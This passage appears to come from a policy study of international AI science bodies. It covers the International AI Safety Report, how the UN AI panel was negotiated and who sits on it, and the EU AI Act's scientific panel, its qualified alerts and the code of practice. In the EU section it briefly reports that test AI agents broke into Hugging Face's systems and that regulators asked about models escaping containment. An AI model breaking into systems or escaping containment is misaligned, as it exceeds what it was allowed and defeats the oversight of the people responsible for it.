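The earliest criticism on record came from a panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, who had two objections printed at the end of the interim report. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democracy and the spread of information, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

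In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio acknowledged that it was incomplete, attributed this to the short time available, and promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI's benefits. The first full edition had sections on both, along with bias, privacy, copyright and the concentration of the market in a few companies. The second edition dropped all of these sections but kept one on jobs and added one on human autonomy.

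Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower scope. Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier of AI, so a careful review is most useful there, and a narrower report complements other work, including the UN panel's. Both reasons make sense, and covering fewer topics lets the writers treat each one properly. But the team settled the new scope before the UN panel had any members, so readers who cared most about discrimination or privacy had to wait for a different body to cover those topics. Critics who already thought the project was too concerned with speculative dangers had little reason to change their minds.

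The report also depends heavily on the UK. The British government publishes it and owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 people named in the 2026 secretariat worked at the AI Security Institute. Ali's article for Princeton called the first edition a "U.K. government report". Bengio responds that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and nothing in the published record suggests it broke that promise. The greater danger is probably financial, since a single government could end the series by withdrawing its staff.

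British officials have treated the secretariat's home as temporary since at least January 2025, when they said that discussions at the UN and among the national AI safety institutes would inform the choice of a long-term one. A year later the secretariat had not moved. Five of its staff worked at Mila, the institute founded by the report's chair, Bengio, and the rest came from the host government.

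Bengio's position is unusually strong. The 2026 report states that the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content", while the 2024 procedures give the final decision to the chair. These are compatible only while he and the writers agree, and the public might not learn of a disagreement. He also runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and has signed appeals for binding limits on the technology. He tries to keep these roles apart. When he said in the Transformer interview that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, he spoke as a researcher and not as the report's chair. Readers who dislike his politics may not find this distinction convincing, even if the text is balanced.

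The choice of contributors offers some protection against this. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to all three editions, and Kapoor, who helped write the two full ones, are well known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do. The economist Daron Acemoglu, another sceptic, advised on both full editions. IDAIS has no comparable group of sceptics among its signatories. Yann LeCun, who has dismissed fears of an existential threat in much stronger terms, is not on any of the Safety Report's contributor lists.

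The principles require writers to show where experts disagree and why. In the interim report, the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", and they repeated this in January 2025. According to the interim report, some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or even likely. A minister cannot tell from this whether the second group is half of the field or a small minority. The 2026 edition partly addresses the problem with forecasts that put numbers on some of these expectations.

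Formal dissent is harder to find in the full editions. Neither has a section of differing views like the one that contained Seoighe's objections, though the rules also allow dissent in footnotes. The panel's later comments may have satisfied everyone, or nominees may have seen little point in publicly objecting to a text that their governments never had to approve.

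## The UN scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 experts, whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026 for three-year terms. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and report on it once a year. They cover much more than safety, including jobs, health care, languages and children's rights. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the panel has a formal mandate from the UN's members. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel cannot cover the main subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

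### What governments argued about

In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that examined international cooperation on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Member states agreed to create both that September, in the Global Digital Compact. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the advisory body gave Guterres policy advice, while the panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy.

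The Compact left the details to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led in 2025. The hardest question was how close governments should be to the scientists. *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recalls that developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Its author, Oweke, writes that richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, and richer countries might describe their position more favorably.

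The Group of 77 supported an "inter-governmental structure" and argued that the panel should embody inclusivity and fair representation. There is a good case for this, because a country with few AI researchers and no large AI company has little chance of getting its questions onto a scientific agenda unless its government can put them there. But a government that can guide a panel can also steer it away from unwelcome evidence. When the Assembly later appointed the members, the European Union called the panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". Both wanted what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy, but the Group of 77 expected it to come from government participation, while the European Union expected it to come from keeping governments out.

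The drafts show how the negotiators looked for a compromise. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the March 2025 draft, which had two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the panel's output, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), civil society groups said the division of labour was unclear. They wanted protection against "corporate capture and/or state dominance", and asked that experts keep disclosing their interests after appointment.

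In May, the negotiators replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40. A separate committee would choose the panel's members. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it would have 20 seats, half for state nominees and half for people chosen by the Secretary-General. By June, negotiators had removed most of this detail, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), Global Partners Digital welcomed improvements in the May draft, but by mid-June it had "serious concerns" about whether the process would produce anything transparent and based on human rights.

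The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, giving "due consideration" to government nominees. The Assembly then appoints them. Governments have no part in drafting or approving the panel's reports. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, may update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. Members must keep disclosing their conflicts of interest, as the civil society groups had asked, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

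### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* lists the expertise the UN wanted: core AI fields such as machine learning and AI safety, applied work in areas such as health and climate, and related subjects such as ethics and governance. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 was selected.

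Guterres explained in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The UN says that reviewers assessed expertise first, and that the final choice also took account of discipline, region, gender and level of development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible. The UN has not explained how it weighted these criteria, so it is hard to judge how much the final list depended on scientific merit rather than on balance across the other criteria.

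Guterres announced his list of nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly considered it eight days later. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

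The American delegate called the panel and the global dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer quotes another line from the American statement, that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection is stronger against what its work might lead to than against the work itself. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution pass without a vote.

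Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because he is a manager at a leading state-owned bank and has ties to other Russian institutions. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39 members, and it abstained. China and Iran both voted for the list and asked the panel to attend to developing countries. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

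### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a short biography of each person. The table uses the main post given there. Its regional figures are based on nationality because the UN's are.

| Coded by | Category | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Main employer | University | 26 |
| | Company | 7 |
| | Public research institute or programme | 3 |
| | Non-profit or news organisation | 2 |
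| | Not stated | 2 |
| Discipline | Computer science, AI and data science | 32 |
| | Social science, philosophy, policy and journalism | 5 |
| | Physics | 2 |
| | Medicine | 1 |
| UN regional group | Western Europe and others | 15 |
| | Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| | Africa | 8 |
| | Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| | Eastern Europe | 3 |

At least 29 panel members are academic scientists. One of them, Tuka Alhanai of New York University Abu Dhabi, is also a partner in an AI services firm. The other 28 make up 70% of the panel, which is a higher share of academics than among the signatories of any of the first four IDAIS statements. Two more members, Carlos Coello Coello and Haitao Song, have research backgrounds, but their biographies list no employer.

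Oweke writes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main posts at "U.S. big tech firms". The members' biographies support that count if Salesforce counts as big tech. Its chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, is also a Stanford professor. The other three are Meta research director Maximilian Nickel, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, whom CTV News describes as a senior director for research and engineering. The remaining members from companies work for Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS, whose chief executive is Awa Bousso Dramé.

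The four members at American technology companies count as Italian, German, Ethiopian and French. Another six members work at universities in the United States, and only two of them, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American nationals. At least ten members therefore have American employers, even though the panel can have only two members of any nationality. The limit stops any government from filling the panel with its citizens, but it does much less to spread the seats among the places where people do the research.

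Half of Africa's eight members hold their main posts at universities in Europe or North America, and only Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere in Uganda work mainly at African universities. Experts who have moved abroad may still know their region's problems well. For example, Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. By nationality, the Western group has 38% of the seats but only about 15% of the UN's member states. The panel is still much more geographically diverse than the writing team of the International AI Safety Report.

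The panel is less varied by discipline. Four in five members are computer scientists or work in closely related fields. Guterres said at a UN press conference that the panel covered public health, childhood development and human rights, and it does include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Bilal Mateen, a physician. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist at Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is the only member whose biography mentions a career in economics, although the economy is one of the panel's seven subjects.

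### The climate panel as a comparison

People who propose scientific bodies for AI usually have climate change in mind. In 2024, researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment cited climate change as evidence that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which provides that understanding, was founded in 1988, and governments take part in almost every stage of its work.

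A plenary of member governments sets the IPCC's rules and agrees on the outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects the authors from among them. The IPCC does not pay the authors, who normally rely on their employers. The authors send a first draft to expert reviewers and a second to both experts and governments. Finally, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors in the room to make sure the wording agrees with the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters themselves without line-by-line editing.

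| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Governments and observers nominate, the bureau selects | Open call, Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| Rules of procedure | Government plenary decides | Left open by the resolution, so the panel has to decide |
| Approval of the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The panel alone |
| Outside review | Rounds for experts and governments | Optional consultation of experts |
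| Time for a full assessment | Six to seven years | One year |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential disclosure to a standing committee | Disclosure required, with no committee specified |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and Oweke notes that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. It also lets governments weaken findings they dislike. But a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary will find it awkward to dismiss the science later. No government has committed itself to the AI panel's findings in this way.

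The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would double about ten times in a six-year IPCC cycle. An annual report can keep up better, and the panel may also publish thematic briefs between reports, though Oweke points out that these receive less scientific scrutiny. Intermediate timetables are also possible, since the UN-backed body on biodiversity, which Oweke also uses as an example, takes about three years to complete an assessment.

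The panel's speed is easier to defend than its lack of detailed rules. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The panel's leaders had to devise procedures and apply them while 40 people in different time zones, most of them new to the UN, were already writing a report. The lack of preset rules gave the scientists unusual freedom, but it also meant that nobody outside the panel could check whether they had followed their own procedures.

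### The secretariat and its donors

Governments wanted the UN to provide administrative help without influencing the content. According to Oweke, they also preferred to draw on the whole UN system rather than give the job to ODET alone, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. Guterres nevertheless chose ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, to coordinate the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The panel's first report lists 21 people, nine of whom come from ODET, including Gill.

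The panel has some safeguards for its independence. The UN does not review or approve its findings. The three people who helped edit and draft the report work for the UN's university but answer to the panel on content. Members are formally "experts on mission" and promise not to take instructions from any government.

The resolution required Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" when the UN was short of cash. When he presented his list of members, a South African journalist asked how an organisation that expected to run out of money by July could pay for a new body. Guterres replied that he had no doubt he could find funds for something of global interest. The money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. In the report, the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

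### Four months to a first report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Guterres told them at the meeting that they had a few months to establish working methods, form working groups and deliver a substantive assessment, according to a United Nations transcript. They needed to finish before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. In April, Spain hosted their first in-person meeting, which Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened in the lower house of parliament. His speech is in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026).

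The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports holding a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings in about three months. Its report came out on 1 July. The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for the July meeting, but the panel called this one preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. Wider consultation with outside experts was also due after publication, whereas the IPCC's reviewers comment beforehand.

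The haste shows in some small errors that another round of review would probably have caught. The 386 references include several duplicates, and one article on flattering chatbots appears twice in a row. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous".

The report's main warning is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the "evidence dilemma" that this creates, so the earlier report directly influenced at least this point. The panel's report also discusses topics that the Safety Report leaves largely to others, including machine translation for Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Such translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told patients that they had received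 intravenous insecticide when the original said antibiotics. The panel concludes that AI is not ready for such high-stakes uses unless people have adapted and tested it for the language.

The panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, but its text shows gaps in evidence more clearly than disagreements among its 40 members. In a section on these gaps, the panel explains that economists' forecasts of productivity differ because they make different assumptions about how firms will adopt AI and what new tasks will appear. It also says that researchers poorly understand how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The text represents a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point and there are no dissenting notes, so governments cannot tell how many members supported a given sentence.

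One passage comes close to breaking the rule against prescribing policy. The panel describes existing forums for governments, developers and scientists, including the AI summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and says more sustained processes are needed. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". This may well be right, but the UN created the panel and supplies its secretariat, so sceptics of the UN's role in AI are unlikely to see this as neutral science.

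### Geneva and the critics

The Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July, took place in Geneva alongside an existing UN technology summit. The UN expected more than 30 panel members to attend. Governments had less than a week to read the report beforehand, and they did not have to endorse it or respond to its findings. Under the resolution, participants hear a presentation of the report and hold thematic discussions, and the co-chairs then write a summary. At the launch, Guterres had given governments much more direct advice than the panel was allowed to give, telling them "Do not wait", according to a United Nations transcript.

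Briefing member states, Ressa described the panel as the world's first standing independent scientific body on AI, with "accountability to evidence rather than to politics or profit", according to another United Nations transcript. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden thought it had yet to earn that description. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), notes that the report names its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of interest from individual members. Virginia Dignum had served on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

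Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but the report itself shows why declarations of interest would help. A box on open-source AI describes Meta's Llama models as "powerful" and mentions Sberbank's GigaChat, with a link to a post on the bank's corporate blog. Both companies employ panel members. The box lists models from many countries, and there is no sign that either member wrote it or pressed for the references. But readers can't rule out either possibility without knowing who drafted the passage and whether anyone with an interest stepped aside.

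Two of the article's other criticisms are weaker. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments filter the panel's text, but the UN states that governments do not review it, and the panel claims full discretion over the content. The article also complains that catastrophic risk takes attention away from the everyday harms and inequalities of existing AI. The co-chairs focused on catastrophe in their launch statements, but five of the report's eight headline findings concern unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, shared reality or human rights. A fairer criticism is that the panel never explains how it ranked its priorities.

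Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems, yet takes many of its claims about capabilities from developers or organisations close to them. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because companies often have the only data on their newest models. The panel could still have marked such sources, as the International AI Safety Report does with an asterisk.

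The panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" drew a different objection. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU and argues that the people who design and train the systems have gradually disappeared from the wording. He credits the panel with stating elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The definition has no legal force, but governments copy definitions from each other, and Salvaggio traces the panel's to the OECD's.

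### The 2027 report and the panel's future

The panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and perhaps on AI in courts, financial markets and space. It has offered to take on new tasks from member states, which gives governments some of the influence over the agenda that developing countries had wanted. The resolution lets it set up working groups and elect up to three vice-chairs, but the July report identifies only the co-chairs and does not list any working groups or their members.

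The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That Dialogue has a more political task than the first because its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Delegates will therefore have more reason to look for findings in the report that they can use, and to dispute those they cannot accept.

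The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when governments review the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. By then the panel will have had time to produce one full annual report. Its members' terms run until 11 February 2029, but the resolution does not guarantee that the panel will last that long.

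## The European Union's scientific panel and code of practice

The European Union's scientific panel can send the European Commission a formal warning about an AI model, and the Commission then has two weeks to decide what to do. Governments, by contrast, are free to ignore the UN panel's reports. The EU panel has 60 members, and its legal basis is the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises companies offering general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities can also ask the panel for help.

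The Act also provided for a code of practice that shows these companies how they can comply. Independent experts, many of them academics, led its drafting in 2024 and 2025, before the panel had any members.

### Sixty seats

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else. Each of these countries should have one to three nationals on the panel, if suitable people apply.

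Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, blamed these quotas on the member states, which had to approve the regulation. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced AI, but the European Commission found someone from every EU country. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page also lists 11 members from outside the favoured group: two each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The page names only the successful candidates, so it does not show whether the quotas kept out stronger ones.

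The quotas are based on nationality, so they do not guarantee that members work in the EU. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The other two work at Oxford and Cambridge. Unlike the rules for the UN panel, the regulation also does not limit how many members can come from the same institution. The University of Cambridge's *CFI members EU scientific panel* names three current and two former members of a single research centre who sit on the panel, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

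The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as "proven scientific impact". They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including testing what models can do, protecting them from theft, and measuring the computing power used to train them. Lawyers and social scientists could qualify through work on discrimination or fundamental rights, but most of the areas are technical.

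The European Commission says that "most experts work in academia", which would mean at least 31 of the panel's 60 members, but its page gives no exact figure. Other members work for organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI is one member from outside academia. Yoshua Bengio is also on the panel.

The Commission reimburses panel members' travel but pays them only when it appoints them to lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. Members may also start work on their own initiative, but the regulation does not provide for paying them for it.

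### The qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

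An alert goes through five steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They do not need an invitation from the Commission, and they can ask for hearings with companies and other interested parties to gather evidence.
2. They set out the facts and their reasons, and identify a contact at the company.
3. A majority of the panel votes for the alert, which means at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled.
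4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel. The AI Office has two weeks to assess it, counted from when it has all the information it asked for.
5. The AI Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and uses its powers. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. A rapporteur and two other experts then advise the Commission.

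The Commission therefore has to consider an alert but does not have to act on it, since under Article 90 it only "may" use its powers. The AI Office must explain why if it refuses to obtain company information for the panel, but the regulation does not require an explanation for closing an alert. The public might never hear of an alert, because the rules on publication mention the panel's opinions and recommendations but not its alerts.

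The panel may also struggle to get the evidence for an alert. To request confidential information from a company, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then weighs the request against the need to protect the company's trade secrets. If it agrees, only that member and the other experts assigned to the task may see the material. An alert needs a majority, so members who have not seen the evidence may have to rely on the judgement of a few colleagues who have.

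The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, had foreseen some of these problems. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) pointed out that the draft regulation set no deadlines for the AI Office. The ICCL also wanted the AI Office to publish its decisions on the panel's requests, and thought that members' duty of professional secrecy already protected companies enough. The final regulation has the two-week deadlines, but it keeps the wording on trade secrets and requires the AI Office to report its decisions on information requests only to the AI Board.

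### The panel's first six months

Applications to the panel closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. Two months later, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. The panel already had an urgent subject by then, because AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about such incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

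Panel members contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than any available for IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because it comes from the institution that used the advice. But the Commission did not say which questions came from the panel, and its staff might have asked some of them anyway.

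Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company can decline to answer a scientist's question at a summit, but it risks a fine if it misleads the Commission about the same matter.

The panel's influence on the earlier requests is less clear. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office followed the experts' advice when it asked about security, outside testing and monitoring. Mondaq dates the first requests on these subjects to 29 August, six weeks before the special meeting. The panel had met by then, so it could have advised on them, but the October meeting cannot have prompted them.

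The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no qualified alert. The members were meeting in person for the first time and were still deciding what their initial work should cover. An alert about the recent incidents would probably have added little, since the AI Office was already investigating.

A future alert about an unreleased model could face a legal objection. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act would apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. If companies challenge this interpretation and win, the panel could find it harder to get action on a dangerous model before its release.

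### Drafting the code of practice

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of whom had university posts, to lead the drafting of the code. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part.

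The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, because they know most about their own systems. This gave them closer contact with the drafters than most participants had.

The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies to those whose models pose systemic risks. That chapter kept a commitment to independent outside testing, with some exceptions. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third draft moved it out of the group that every signatory would have to assess.

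Zenner attributes much of the code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who had practical expertise and "put in countless hours". He observed the process from the European Parliament, so this is an informed opinion. His account fits the pattern of the International AI Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani, one of that report's younger writers, also worked on the code.

The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

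The chairs kept outside testing in the code, and it later became a subject of enforcement. ECO reports that the AI Office used its first requests for information to ask companies how external experts had tested their models. Four of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting (Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Céline Castets-Renard and Markus Anderljung) later joined the scientific panel, so they can now help with that enforcement.

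### Who counts as independent

Panel members may not be employed by, or have a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The call for applications required people to meet this condition from the day they applied, so a company researcher could not qualify by promising to resign if selected. The rule also covers small providers, so a professor who advises a small firm selling medical AI could be ineligible, even though the panel mainly works on general-purpose models. The regulation leaves some room for judgement, because it refers to relationships that "could affect" a member's independence.

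Applicants also had to declare jobs, advisory posts and research support from the previous five years, including support for their institution, as well as investments and the relevant interests of close family. The Commission must publish the members' declarations, which the UN does not have to do for its panel.

The rule against company ties became narrower during drafting. ICCL's submission quotes a draft that barred "financial or other interests" in a provider, while the final article covers only employment and contracts. Former company employees can therefore join, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. A company grant to a university laboratory must be declared, but probably does not disqualify a researcher who has no personal contract with the company. The rule mainly excludes people who currently work for both a university and a company, including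 several members of the UN panel.

ICCL had argued for strict independence before the Commission wrote the regulation. Its *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) warned that AI companies had spent years funding academics to influence regulators indirectly. It also cited a March 2024 judgment, *D&A Pharma*, as an example of a company successfully challenging a decision because the experts behind it were not objectively impartial. An AI company under investigation could use the same argument, and an expert's links to a competitor might help its case as much as links to the company itself.

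ICCL's legal argument is its best. Its argument about the supply of experts is less convincing, because ICCL quotes an American official who found truly neutral academics "increasingly rare", yet assures the Commission that it "will not find it difficult" to recruit an impartial panel. ICCL answers that the EU and its member states fund excellent academics themselves, but public funding does not give researchers access to companies' unreleased models.

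Zenner argues for more flexibility, writing that the best AI researchers often have some connection with industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to look for weaknesses in models. He would accept such people if enough members had no ties and the panel was impartial as a group. Hundreds of people applied, so the rule did not leave the Commission short of candidates, but the number of applicants does not show how many leading specialists the rule kept away.

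A strict rule on current company ties seems worth its drawbacks for a body whose advice can lead to legal action. A conflict of interest could give a company grounds to have a decision overturned, whereas in a dialogue it would only embarrass the organisers. The panel can still question company researchers at hearings without giving them a vote. Industry also has seats on a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Former employees also bring inside knowledge, though it goes out of date quickly in this field.

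The rules do much less to protect the panel's independence from the Commission. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but the Commission selects them, assigns their tasks, provides their secretariat and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. He can explain each body's needs to the other, but he also advises the office that decides whether to act on the panel's alerts.

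## Why many academic scientists stay out or are left out

Most academic scientists who work on AI have never been invited to join a safety dialogue or an advisory body. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) identified 165,226 different authors on AI papers posted on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. Many of them are students, company staff or scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool. Even so, IDAIS, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore conferences and the UN and EU panels have together given academics only a few hundred places, and some people hold several.

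The low numbers therefore need little explanation. The more useful questions are why organisers choose some people over others, why some of those they invite decline or can't come, and why some take part once and don't return. Hardly anyone has studied these questions directly. Most of the evidence is about scientists' attitudes or collaborations in general, so applying it to AI dialogues takes some inference.

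### Never invited

Organisers tend to invite people they know or know of. The 2023 guide for organisers recommended well-connected participants who were keen to work on safety, and the lists of names overlap a good deal. For example, all four IDAIS founders help steer the Singapore conference, and five people with ties to one Cambridge research centre sit on the EU panel.

The overlap extends to research on cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the United States and China as its main example, but none of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. They include Yoshua Bengio, two people from the Safe AI Forum and several from the Oxford Martin initiative that co-hosted the London dialogue.

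The overlap between participant lists is easy to count, but its cause is conjecture because organisers don't normally publish the names of people they considered and passed over. If only a few dozen academics know both the technology and the policy well, they would appear on several lists even if no organiser relied on friends.

Language and region may also limit who takes part. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to provide translators and glossaries of safety terms, which implies that they expected some scientists to struggle in English. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was only in English, and although it reached 92 countries, just 8% of those who named their country worked in China. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* estimates that almost 30% of the world's scientific papers have a Chinese author. The comparison is rough because that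 figure covers all of science, but the gap is wide. Of the 714 survey respondents who worked in 47 low- and middle-income countries, 60% were in China or India, leaving fewer than 300 in the other 45 countries.

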